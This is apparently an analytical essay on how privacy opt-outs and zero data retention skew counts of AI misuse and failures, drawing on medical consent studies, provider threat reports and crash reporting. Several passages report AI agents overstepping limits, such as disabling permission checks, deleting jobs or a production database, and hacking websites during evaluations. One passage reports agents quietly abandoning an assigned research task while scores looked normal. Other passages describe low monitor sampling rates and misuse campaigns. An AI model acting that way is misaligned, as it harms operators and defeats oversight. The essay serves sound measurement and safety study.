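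People who asked for less money for their data tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and such people were also easier to persuade. A company that chooses the most persuasive design therefore gets even more of the people who would have agreed most readily. For a sample of a given size, that design produced data that were less representative in age, income and education. At a given price, switching from the design that collected the most data to the least biased one reduced the bias by 46% on average and the amount of data by only 8%. Persuasion can also reduce bias, because once the most willing people have agreed, any further recruits come from the groups that were missing.

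The effect of the default is more relevant to AI than that of the price list, because ChatGPT offers a training switch and no payment. For the default, the evidence of a trade-off between sample size and representativeness is weak. How far it swayed people was almost unrelated to how much they valued their data (a correlation of −0.04, against −0.46 for the price list), so an opt-out default may enlarge a sample without skewing it much further. However, Lin and Strulov-Shlain judged representativeness by demographic traits, and a sample can match the population on those traits and still contain too few people who misuse a product.

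### Dislike of sharing and fear of what the data reveal

One ChatGPT user may turn off training because she dislikes the thought of strangers reading her conversations, and another because he fears what they would find. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, calls the dislike an intrinsic preference and the fear an instrumental one. Only the fear directly connects opting out to what an investigator wants to measure. The economist Gary Becker wrote in 1980 that people value privacy for itself but also because it "raises the probability that their crimes would succeed".

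Lin's experiment collected information about people who later refused to share it, about whom researchers usually know nothing. Participants completed a market research survey that asked about their income and whether they planned to buy a digital device. They learned only after finishing it that a smartwatch company wanted their answers. They could share or withhold each one, and sharing more improved their chances of winning a gift card. For one group, the content of their answers did not affect the reward. The other group learned that the company wanted high earners who planned to buy a device, and that their chances would rise or fall with how well they fitted that description.

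When the reward was the same for everyone, the people who shared their buying plans had similar plans to the whole group. When the reward depended on their answers, those who shared were keener to buy than average, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.065). Neither group showed significant selection on income. Richer participants had more to gain from revealing their income but also disliked revealing it more, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The average can therefore stay undistorted even when some people have a reason to withhold their data, provided that enough people without that reason are just as likely to withhold theirs.

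Participants also understood the incentives fairly accurately when Lin explained them in plain language. A fraudster who understood OpenAI's rules would gain little from opting out of training, because OpenAI checks her chats for abuse either way. Zero data retention (ZDR) or a model running on her own computer would protect her more. Opting out of training should therefore be weaker evidence of misuse than an arrangement that stops OpenAI from storing or examining chats, although many users probably misunderstand what the opt-out does.

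### Advertising and online tracking

Since 2010, Americans have been able to opt out of advertising based on their browsing by clicking a small icon on an advert and then using a separate website. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions on an ad exchange came from users who had opted out. These users tended to be more technically sophisticated. Opt-out rates were also higher in cities with older and wealthier residents, but the people who opted out were not necessarily older or wealthier than their neighbours.

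If users hid 0.23% of AI use, and misuse were ten times as common there as elsewhere, the observed rate of misuse would be 2% too low. The error can be larger for very rare events. If only five people are attempting a certain kind of attack and all five have opted out, the observed rate is zero.

More people refuse when a website has to ask them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which companies had to follow from May 2018, requires consent for much online tracking. Aridor, Che and Salz (2022), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied a company that follows shoppers across travel websites and compared European sites with sites in countries without the law. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by about 12.5%. (It counted cookies, the small files that identify a browser, so this is not quite a count of people.)

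The consumers who remained were 8% more trackable, meaning the company saw a larger share of them repeatedly, and advertisers came to bid more for them on average. One explanation is that some privacy-conscious people had previously deleted their cookies or used private browsing, so the company mistook them for a new customer on every visit. When those people opted out, the duplicates disappeared from its data. Aridor and colleagues find that this explanation fits the advertising results better than the alternative, which is that infrequent visitors trusted the websites less and refused more often.

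An AI provider's failure rate could have the same problem with its denominator. If people who open a new account for every few questions switch to a service that keeps no records, the provider loses many accounts but few failures. Its failures per account then rise even though the model is no worse.

### Patients who refuse researchers

Medicine has better evidence because hospitals hold records on patients who refuse to take part in research, and ethics committees sometimes allow researchers to compare them with those who take part. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to reuse health records. In the 13 that used only an opt-in procedure, 84% of people consented overall, but rates in individual studies ranged from 19% to 99%.

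Only one study directly compared opt-in and opt-out procedures. Australian researchers who wanted to link infants' vaccination records to their hospital visits randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to one procedure or the other. In the opt-in group, 21% of mothers agreed to the use of their children's data, while 96% of those in the opt-out group did not object to it. The mothers who opted in were older, better educated and richer than those who did not. The mothers who opted out showed no statistically significant differences in age, education or income from those who stayed in, but only 25 opted out, so the study could have detected only large differences.

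Differences in the outcome itself are more worrying for counting failures than differences in education or income. In one of the reviewed studies, of a breast cancer registry in New Zealand, about 10% of patients with invasive cancer had not consented. Of these, 13% had metastatic disease (cancer that had spread to other parts of the body), compared with 3% of consenting patients. Researchers using only the consenting patients would therefore have put the metastatic share at 3% instead of about 4%, and would have missed roughly a third of the metastatic cases. Not all of the non-consenting patients had refused. Some may never have received the consent form, and the registry could not tell the two groups apart.

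Macleod and Watt (2008), in *The impact of consent on observational research*, reviewed the medical records of women with breast cancer in Glasgow without needing their consent, and asked for it only later, for a questionnaire. When they repeated the analysis with only the women who consented, the data no longer included anyone with locally advanced or metastatic cancer.

Adjusting for known traits may not remove selection bias. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, studied 2,202 men due to have their first prostate biopsy at a veterans' hospital in North Carolina. Researchers had asked all of them to join a separate study that involved giving blood and completing questionnaires, and 1,238 gave written consent. The biopsies found cancer in 58% of the men who consented and 69% of those who did not. After adjustment for age, race,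 earlier test results and other factors, the men who consented still had 59% lower odds of cancer. The size of the gap is uncertain, since a separate analysis of Black men found 22% lower odds, a difference that could be due to chance.

These records would be missing not at random, because men who matched on the measured traits still differed in their cancer risk. The men are very unlikely to have refused in order to hide a cancer diagnosis, since the researchers approached them before the biopsy. Zheng and colleagues suggest that healthier people, or those more engaged in preventive care, are more likely to volunteer for research. Giving blood is more demanding for a patient than letting someone read his records, so this gap in risk may be larger than an ordinary data opt-out would produce.

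People who do not consent to sharing their data can have more of some illnesses and less of others than those who do. In *REPRESENT*, a study of more than 40,000 people admitted to hospital in Switzerland, 64% did not grant general consent for research use of their data. Those who consented were older and better off, and had more cancer and chronic heart disease but less drug abuse and dementia. Research limited to them would overstate some illnesses and understate others. An AI dataset could also overstate some problems and understate others, for example if users readily share conversations containing factual mistakes but withhold those about drugs or self-harm.

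### Websites that refuse AI training

Website owners can also opt out of AI training, and their choices are easier to study because they are public. Owners usually opt out by adding a line to robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs (crawlers) which pages they may collect. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The addresses came from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies much of the web and is the main source of web data for training AI models. For comparison, Lawenda took a random sample of 10,000 addresses from the official register of Slovak domains.

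Of the reachable Slovak sites on the Common Crawl list, 2.94% opted out, compared with 4.30% in the random sample, so the list understated refusal by about a third. Some sites refuse AI training by blocking Common Crawl's crawler, and those sites rarely get onto the list. Sites missing from the list were nearly eight times as likely to block that crawler as sites on it (2.75% against 0.35%), whereas other kinds of opt-out were about equally common in both groups. Lawenda calls the result close to definitional, but an estimate of refusal from the list alone would still be wrong. OpenAI's Signals data include nobody who has opted out, so they would be even less suitable for studying training opt-outs.

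Lawenda also worked out who had set each signal. On the Czech and Slovak lists, more than 70% of opt-outs were defaults set by platforms or hosting companies, nearly all of them by Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. When a platform opted its customers out by default, 60% to 95% of their sites carried the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch the setting on themselves. Most Czech opt-outs therefore reflect a decision by Shoptet, and many shopkeepers may not know about it.

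The same distinction applies to AI users. An employee whose firm has zero data retention (ZDR), or a developer whose employer's Google Cloud contract exempts it from prompt logging, did not personally choose to hide her prompts. It is therefore less likely that their records are missing because of something they did. A provider can adjust for the remaining differences in industry or country.

### Firms that declined Claude Fable 5

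Requiring users to leave records can drive some of them away. One example is Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5, which began in June 2026 and was meant to catch misuse spread over many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule changed the terms only for organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR). It did not affect consumers, whose chats the company already kept.

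*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many of those organisations declined to use the model. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* names financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms among those unable to adopt it. Kanchwala's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft stopped employees from using Fable 5 in its internal version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but let them continue using Claude models with ZDR. Some of the use that Anthropic wanted to monitor therefore moved to models where it still kept no content.

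The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5. It did not want to expose its private test questions, which would be worthless if they leaked into training data. The foundation had no apparent interest in misusing the model, and its refusal left the public without an independent measurement.

Firms could also accept the rule for only part of their work. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that an organisation with ZDR can turn on retention for a single workspace, a separate area within its account. A bank could use Fable 5 to write routine code and keep client files on an older model under ZDR. Anthropic would then have records from the bank, but only of its least sensitive work.

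Required retention can therefore give a provider almost complete coverage of a new model without revealing anything about the users it could not see before. In the earlier example, 200,000 of a million accounts are hidden. Suppose the provider launches a new model that requires retention, and the 800,000 visible accounts switch to it while the hidden ones stay on the old model. If the hidden accounts belong to cautious hospitals and insurers, misuse of the new model will run at 1 per 1,000, compared with 0.84 when everyone used the old one. The new model will appear to have 19% more misuse, although nobody has changed their behaviour. If the hidden accounts are instead riskier, with 3 cases per 1,000, the new model will appear 29% safer than the old one was, although the riskier accounts are still active on the old model, where the provider cannot see them.

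Anthropic does not appear to have published how many customers declined the model. DeepLearning.AI's article cites an August risk report in which the company predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. Anthropic has since relaxed it. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. If the firms that declined now adopt the model, its mix of users will change again, and that alone could change the misuse rate.

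### Whether hidden users misuse AI more or less

Misuse is probably less common among approved ZDR customers. The provider knows who they are. They could lose their contracts, and OpenAI makes them responsible for their users' conduct. Many work in regulated industries, where an employee who used a model for fraud might well face an internal investigation.

When a provider approves a firm for zero data retention (ZDR), it does not approve each person who uses the firm's product. An approved firm may run a public chatbot whose users it cannot identify. Criminals can also take over an approved account. Anthropic writes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some misuse involves stolen or misappropriated credentials of enterprise customers, and that this misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic was defending its retention rule, so it had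 an interest in making this point. Still, the mechanism is plausible, since anyone who steals a ZDR customer's credentials also gets that customer's privacy.

People who plan to misuse a model may instead look for ways to leave no record. Lin's experiment modestly supports the idea that people withhold data that could count against them, although it was about shopping plans, not crime. The people most determined to avoid detection can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Their activity then doesn't appear in any provider's figures, so a provider's reported misuse rate can be correct for its own service but lower than the rate for AI use in general.

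Both expectations may be correct, because they mostly concern different people. Suppose the 200,000 hidden accounts all belong to vetted firms and have a misuse rate of 0.2 per 1,000. If criminals took over and misused 160 of them, fewer than one in 1,000, the hidden rate would rise to the visible rate of 1 per 1,000. With any more takeovers, the visible rate would understate the overall rate instead of overstating it. A provider could therefore be right about nearly all of its ZDR customers and still be wrong about the direction of the bias.

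No AI provider appears to have published misuse rates by privacy setting, so it is unknown whether users who opt out misuse AI more or less often than those who do not. The medical studies show that refusers can differ a great deal from everyone else, but nobody had vetted those patients before letting them refuse. Anthropic could begin to answer the question, without anyone reading a prompt, by publishing how many requests per million its safety classifiers flag with and without ZDR. The comparison would be rough, because a security firm testing its clients' defences may trigger a classifier as often as a criminal does.

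## Which misuse and misbehaviour go unseen

A privacy arrangement hides some kinds of failure almost completely and others hardly at all, mainly because some failures take far more evidence to recognise than others. For example, a classifier can spot a known abuse image from the one request that contains it, but recognising that an agent deleted the wrong files requires knowing which files it was allowed to delete.

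The table sorts failures by the evidence they require, and compares ordinary storage by the provider with zero data retention (ZDR).

| What an observer needs | Example | Under ordinary storage | Under ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | A prohibited question; a known abuse image | Visible | Mostly visible, because classifiers still check each request |
| Many requests over time | Harmless-looking questions that add up to an attack | Visible until the provider deletes the text | Mostly hidden if each check covers one interaction |
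| Traffic from several accounts, or from two users of one account | Rotating accounts; a stolen key | Visible if the provider makes the comparison | Only usage and billing patterns remain |
| The result outside the conversation | Wrong advice; surveillance of third parties | Hidden, but the text helps once someone complains | Hidden, with no text to go back to |
| A reader who knows the context | An agent that exceeds its authority | Visible only if such a person reads the text | Hidden from the provider, though the customer may have logs |

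When users opt out of training, the provider still stores their conversations as usual, but studies such as OpenAI's Signals exclude them. If a firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer sees none of the model's failures there.

### Single requests

The best-recorded misuse is the kind a computer can identify from one file. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images already known to show abuse. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images.

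Only 193 reports concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. This count is probably much less complete than the 12,614, because such cases have no fingerprint and a reviewer may need to read a long stretch of conversation to recognise them. They may well also be rarer among Claude users than uploads of known images.

### Campaigns spread over many sessions

Some misuse consists of requests that are individually unremarkable. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect, questions that security engineers also ask every day.

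In a cruder example from Anthropic, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. This might leave a trace even under ZDR, because Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results and a burst of high scores would stand out. Houze's example would leave no such trace if the classifier scored both questions as harmless.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers the most notable cases Anthropic found, not typical ones, and necessarily omits those the company failed to find. Anthropic attributes most of the discoveries simply to internal detections or investigations, so estimating what it would have missed without stored records takes some guesswork.

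In one case, a single user ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. Anthropic links the campaign with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A file of standing instructions gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions. The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, published reports under the name of a front organisation, wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament.

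Requests to draft testimony or summarise a politician's career are ordinary, and many of these would have passed a check that looked only at the request. A check of a single session could still have exposed the operation, because the instruction file stated its aim openly, though a more careful user would have left the aim out. Without stored records, Anthropic might have caught and stopped one session, but it could hardly have discovered that the testimony, the fake accounts and the files on politicians were part of the same operation.

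An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, which left less evidence in any one of them, to produce fabricated Bengali news supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A custom program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which makes 100 batches, or three or four per account if the operator spread them evenly. An investigator had to notice the same format recurring across accounts to see the scale of the operation.

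Zero data retention (ZDR) would probably not have protected this operator, because it requires the provider's approval, which someone with 29 throwaway accounts is unlikely to get. Ordinary deletion was more likely to hinder an investigation. The program used Claude's API, where unflagged text is deleted within 30 days, so a late investigator would have found only the last month's batches.

### Stolen credentials

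Someone who could never get a ZDR agreement can still steal an API key from a firm that has such an agreement. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, so whoever holds it can send requests as that customer.

In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, which firms had accidentally exposed in public software packages. The attacker rotated among the keys so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the attacker broke into at least 14 of them. In a separate case, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

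If the owners of these keys had been on ZDR, Anthropic would still have had the request volume, the network addresses and any classifier results. A jump in volume is weak evidence, because a product launch can also cause one. The text is much better evidence, since it shows two parties with unrelated purposes using one account. It can also identify the victims, and without it Anthropic might have cancelled the keys without knowing whom to warn.

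Even under ordinary storage, the first records of the month-long campaign would have reached their 30-day limit just as the campaign ended, unless a classifier had flagged them.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, supplies a little more evidence. Anthropic told readers of that report that it had seen attackers use compromised accounts and keys against the customers who owned them, and that it had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. "Several" is not a rate, and the company was defending its retention rule. It does establish that checking requests one by one has missed real attacks.

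Stolen keys also corrupt the records a provider does have, because the malicious requests appear under the key owner's name. If a provider estimates misuse separately for hospitals, banks and retailers to correct for hidden accounts, it will attribute each attack to the key owner's sector.

### Agents that exceed their authority

To tell whether an agent has exceeded its authority, a provider has to know what the agent was authorised to do. Sometimes the limit is in the prompt, as with the retailer that told its coding agent to leave the customer database alone, and anyone with the transcript can see the breach. Often the limit is in a company policy or known only to a manager, so a provider could have the full transcript and still be unable to tell a breach from a routine clean-up.

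According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report describes an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned about the agents from the damage. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but without a transcript it could not confirm this or rule out something worse.

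An agent that oversteps without breaking anything is even harder to find. In the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues, 92 of the 487 records describe failures that no attacker provoked. In one of them, from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live production database, reportedly during a freeze on changes. All but five of the 92 failures caused actual harm. Harmless failures are probably more common than that but go unnoticed, because an agent that opens payroll files it shouldn't read, and does nothing with them, gives nobody a reason to look.

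### Harm outside the conversation

Suppose a small business owner asks a chatbot whether she has to register for a certain tax. The chatbot wrongly answers that she does not, and nine months later she receives a penalty. Nothing in the conversation looks like a failure, and she may have clicked the thumbs-up button.

Suppose a user follows a model's advice and later receives a penalty. If she used a consumer account, the provider probably still has the chat when the penalty arrives. If she used an accounting firm's product built on an API, the provider normally deleted its copy about eight months earlier, or never stored one if the firm had zero data retention (ZDR). In all of these cases, the provider learns about the penalty only if somebody reports it. A stored chat helps only after she complains, when an investigator wants to know what the model told her.

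Kumar and colleagues' registry has only 36 records in which a person acted on what an AI system had produced. Of these, 31 (86%) involved actual harm, compared with 33% of the records in which the agent itself acted. The sample is small, and a registry of agent failures will naturally contain little bad advice. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if bad advice becomes public mainly after it has hurt someone.

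The person harmed may never have used AI. Anthropic's threat report describes a subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. From its records, Anthropic could see how the platform was designed, including the removal of a warrant check from the component that writes intelligence files on phone numbers. It could not see whose numbers the service looked up, because the platform runs on the customer's premises with other models. The platform kept running after Anthropic banned the subscriber.

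The people affected may also not know that AI is involved. In another case, a user linked to an Iranian opposition group cloned an activist's Telegram account and had Claude hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI. A contact who later grew suspicious could report an impostor but would have no reason to report an AI incident.

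Third parties have no say in the user's privacy settings, and either setting can harm them. Zero data retention (ZDR) may hide the evidence of what a user did to them. With retention, the provider stores whatever the user pasted in about them. The people behind the cloned account had Claude analyse about 52,000 of the messages from those conversations.

Anthropic says its visibility into an influence operation ends once the operation is live. It then depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms. It could not establish whether the ghost-written UN testimony reached its intended audience, or find all the channels that carried the fabricated Bengali news. A social media company, by contrast, sees the posts but not the instructions that produced them.

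### A filter that was off for eleven months

Opt-outs are only one reason why a provider fails to see misuse. The largest gap that Anthropic has disclosed came from a configuration error.

Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to converse with its models and rate the replies. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the August risk report, reports roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Only the vendors had vetted these people. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious conversations to review.

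A dashboard would have shown no biological flags for that platform for eleven months, which is about what it would have shown for fifty thousand well-behaved contractors.

Anthropic still had the transcripts when it found the error, so it could review them. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having missed little, because nobody read the transcripts it did not flag.

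Anthropic also corrected its first risk report, from February, which had not considered the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low, instead of the "very low" it had published. According to ai.rud.is, the corrected rating is the one for known chemical and biological weapons. (In its August report, Anthropic also raised the rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from very low to low, for unrelated reasons.) Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it did not know about.

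The review was possible because the contractors' conversations were on file. If the same flag had been set for a customer with ZDR, Anthropic would have lost the classifier results, which are normally all it keeps for those customers, and would have had no text to re-examine.

### Failures on file that nobody recognised

A failure can also be fully recorded and still go unnoticed. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which several Claude agents searched for training data that looked harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent grew uneasy about the task, stopped looking for new techniques, and wrote its decision in a shared notebook. Others followed its example. The automated scores looked normal throughout, and three days passed before someone wondered about the slow progress and opened the notebook.

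Anthropic took longer to notice that models under test had attacked real websites. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) counts 141,006 occasions when models had unintended access to the open internet during an evaluation, including three incidents of hacking. In a letter to the company, the Office of US Rep. Casar says that the earliest incident dated from April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

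This is partly because storing traffic is much cheaper than examining it. According to ai.rud.is, the share of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors sampled ranged from all of the reasoning output of common agent systems down to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. The cybersecurity incidents fell in a category sampled at 0.2%. If an incident ran over 100 model calls and the monitor picked calls independently at that rate, it would examine at least one of them 18% of the time. When it did, it would usually have only one call from which to recognise the attack. A company can therefore store all of its traffic and still examine very little of it.

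Outsiders sometimes supply the missing context. Anthropic found a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Most of the text looked like a local journalist's work, and the investigators knew who had founded the radio station that broadcast it. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. In April 2026, another tip revealed that a few contractors had obtained an API key and used models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable.

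### The skew in public databases

Public databases do not need access to anyone's conversations, so they might catch some of what providers miss, but only if somebody has published something about the incident. Kumar and colleagues, for example, admit a record only if they can retrieve a supporting web page and quote a sentence that establishes the event. They set aside 52 leads that failed this test, a count that excludes incidents firms kept to themselves, since those never become leads.

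Companies seldom publish their own failures. The study *Whose Risks Count?* collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. Half of the 1,901 involved a type of risk that the company's filings did not mention before or after the event.

The filings are also biased toward system failures. They covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. System failures tend to cost the company money. Adding company disclosures to a news-based database would therefore fill some gaps but barely improve coverage of harm to third parties.

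Most of the 9,001 incidents came from news reports grouped together by the OECD's monitor, and the amount of news coverage is a poor guide to the amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The matching entries grew almost tenfold between the two years, while their estimate of the number of such conversations grew by a factor of 1.7.

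These databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, as Mengesha and colleagues also note. When a chatbot conversation harms someone, the family may speak to a journalist, and readers know the product. Neither applies to the retailer's lost day of orders, so consumer products probably make up a larger share of the recorded incidents than of the actual failures. Fabricated news in Bengali, written for rural viewers with limited literacy, would probably not have reached an English-language catalogue if Anthropic had not described it.

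News coverage of Anthropic's August report shows the same preference. The summary in the monitor's entry, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), covers an unreleased model, misalignment, cyber incidents and automated research, but omits the eleven months without biological classifiers. According to The Next Web, most press coverage also led with the misalignment rating.

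Kumar and colleagues' registry draws on 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, so it depends less on the press but more on what security researchers choose to test. Among the cases in which a generative system acted, 24% involved actual harm. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records would raise that share to 40%.

### What a count of banned accounts measures

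Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Like any count of bans, this figure depends partly on how hard the company looks for violations.

The total also mixes very different offences. Anthropic may act against an account for breaching its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported countries, so the total can include both an extortionist and a student who signed up from an unsupported country. The number of accounts also doesn't show how many people were involved or how much harm they did. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 accounts to make fake news that, as far as Anthropic could find, reached few people, while the consultant in Mali needed only one subscription.

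The appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. Users appealed 398,000 times, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 11% of the appeals. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. If everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won, the number would be 42,000. The true number is probably nearer 42,000, because people who run throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal. However, some innocent users will have given up and opened an account elsewhere.

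## What software crash reporting teaches

Software companies have collected automatic failure reports from customers' computers since the 1990s. Many customers decline to send them, so engineers have long had to count failures without reports from some users.

### How Windows counts a crash

Microsoft started Windows Error Reporting in 1999. By 2009, when Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues described it in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, about a billion computers ran its software, and its servers could process more than 100 million reports a day.

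A report begins when Windows detects a failure, such as a program hitting an error it has no code to handle or not responding to the user for five seconds. Windows labels the failure with the program's name and version, the component that failed, and where in that component's code it happened. If the user agrees, Windows sends the label to Microsoft, whose servers count reports with the same label together in a group called a bucket. In over 90% of cases the exchange ends there, because Microsoft already has enough detail about that bucket.

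If the engineers need more information, the servers request a minidump, a small extract of the program's memory, from computers that later have the same failure. If that is not enough, they can request a full copy of the memory or particular files. By default, the system tries to collect three memory dumps per bucket every 30 days. Most crashes therefore only add one to a count, and few people send anything that could contain private text.

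Ideally, each bucket would hold all the reports of one bug and no others. In an internal trial of Office 2010, up to 37% of PowerPoint's reports may have been in the wrong bucket, because the labels split reports of the same bug across several buckets. The counts were still good enough for setting priorities, since a quarter of each program's reports fell into fewer than 1% of its buckets.

Windows Error Reporting counted failures but not use, so its engineers could not calculate failure rates directly. To see whether drivers (the programs that operate devices such as printers) were becoming more reliable, they divided driver crashes by crashes from faulty hardware. This assumes that hardware kept failing at a constant rate, which Glerum and colleagues say they could not prove. Comparing computers that reported different errors was more reliable. Of the computers reporting one particular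 error, 96% ran a certain company's driver, a far larger share than among computers reporting other errors. The company then found the bug in its code. Because everyone in this comparison had agreed to send reports, willingness to report was less likely to distort it.

Microsoft set consent to error reporting to "no" by default. From measurements on more than 100,000 computers, Glerum and colleagues estimated that users submitted 40% to 50% of error reports on Windows XP and 70% to 80% on its successor, Vista. Much of the increase came from letting people agree once to all future reports, which almost doubled the opt-in rate. If users submitted 45% of reports on XP and 75% on Vista, those who upgraded and had as many crashes as before would appear to have 67% more. Vista also reported kinds of failure that XP had ignored. Between 2003 and 2009, the number of reports grew 30-fold while the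 number of computers connecting to Microsoft's update service grew only 13-fold, even though errors per user were falling.

### Failures that block their own report

Some crashes also disable the code that would report them. In a stack overflow, a program uses up the memory that tracks its unfinished tasks. An error handler inside the program needs some of that memory, so it may fail too. Microsoft changed Windows so that the kernel, the core of the operating system, starts the reporting program when the crashed program's own error handling breaks down.

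Windows checks for evidence of a kernel crash the next time the computer starts, so a computer that never starts again sends no report. In February 2007, malware called Renos made the Vista desktop crash repeatedly. The infected computers were unusable but could still start up far enough to send reports, which reached almost 1.2 million a day. One computer sent 27,000 reports. If Renos had done slightly more damage, Microsoft might have received no reports from those computers.

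### Testers who differ from customers

Mozilla tests each version of its Firefox browser on volunteers before general release, first as Nightly and then as Beta. *Predicting the Impact of Crashes Across Release Channels* (Mujahid, Costa and Castelluccio, 2024) describes Nightly users as enthusiasts who usually have more powerful machines than ordinary users. It gives the example of a network bug that froze the browser. The bug was present in both test versions but affected so few testers that Mozilla overlooked it until the general release.

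Beta testers can also make a problem look more common than it is. Overclocked computers, which run the processor faster than its rated speed, produced nearly 5% of crash reports during the beta test of a Windows XP update, but about 1% after its release.

Companies often take whatever beta testers they can get and never check how closely those testers resemble their customers, according to *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, 2018). Mozilla, however, tried to correct for the difference by using statistical matching to pick out Firefox Beta users who resembled the general public, as described in *Finding Firefox Beta Subsets Resembling Release* (Dow-Hygelund, 2021).

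When Mozilla engineers compared two sources of data on the same browser, the crash reports that users chose to submit made Beta look more stable than the public release, while automatic telemetry showed the opposite. One possible reason was that the two sources covered different Beta versions. In 2018, Mozilla launched a dashboard that counted all the crashes telemetry recorded and divided the total by hours of use. Its announcement, *Mission Control 1.0* (2018), calls the submitted reports an "arbitrary sample".

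Automatic counts are also biased just after a release. *Better or worse* (2017) explains that Firefox installs an update when the browser restarts, and a crash forces a restart, so people whose browsers crash often tend to get the new version first. This makes the new version look worse than it is. Crash records also arrive faster from some release channels than others. According to *Crash Ping Submission and Recording Delays by Channel*, Nightly recorded more than 95% of its crashes within a day, but Beta and the public release took at least four days to reach 90%. An engineer who compares versions too early is using incomplete counts.

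### Firms that block reports, and counting who opts out

Organisations can remove many computers from the data with a single decision. Microsoft let administrators turn off error reporting, require it of all employees, or send the reports to their organisation's own server. An organisation that sends nothing to Microsoft may still have good records of its crashes. Glerum and colleagues mention two researchers who used the private-server option to study about 2,000 crashes on 200 computers at the University of California, Berkeley.

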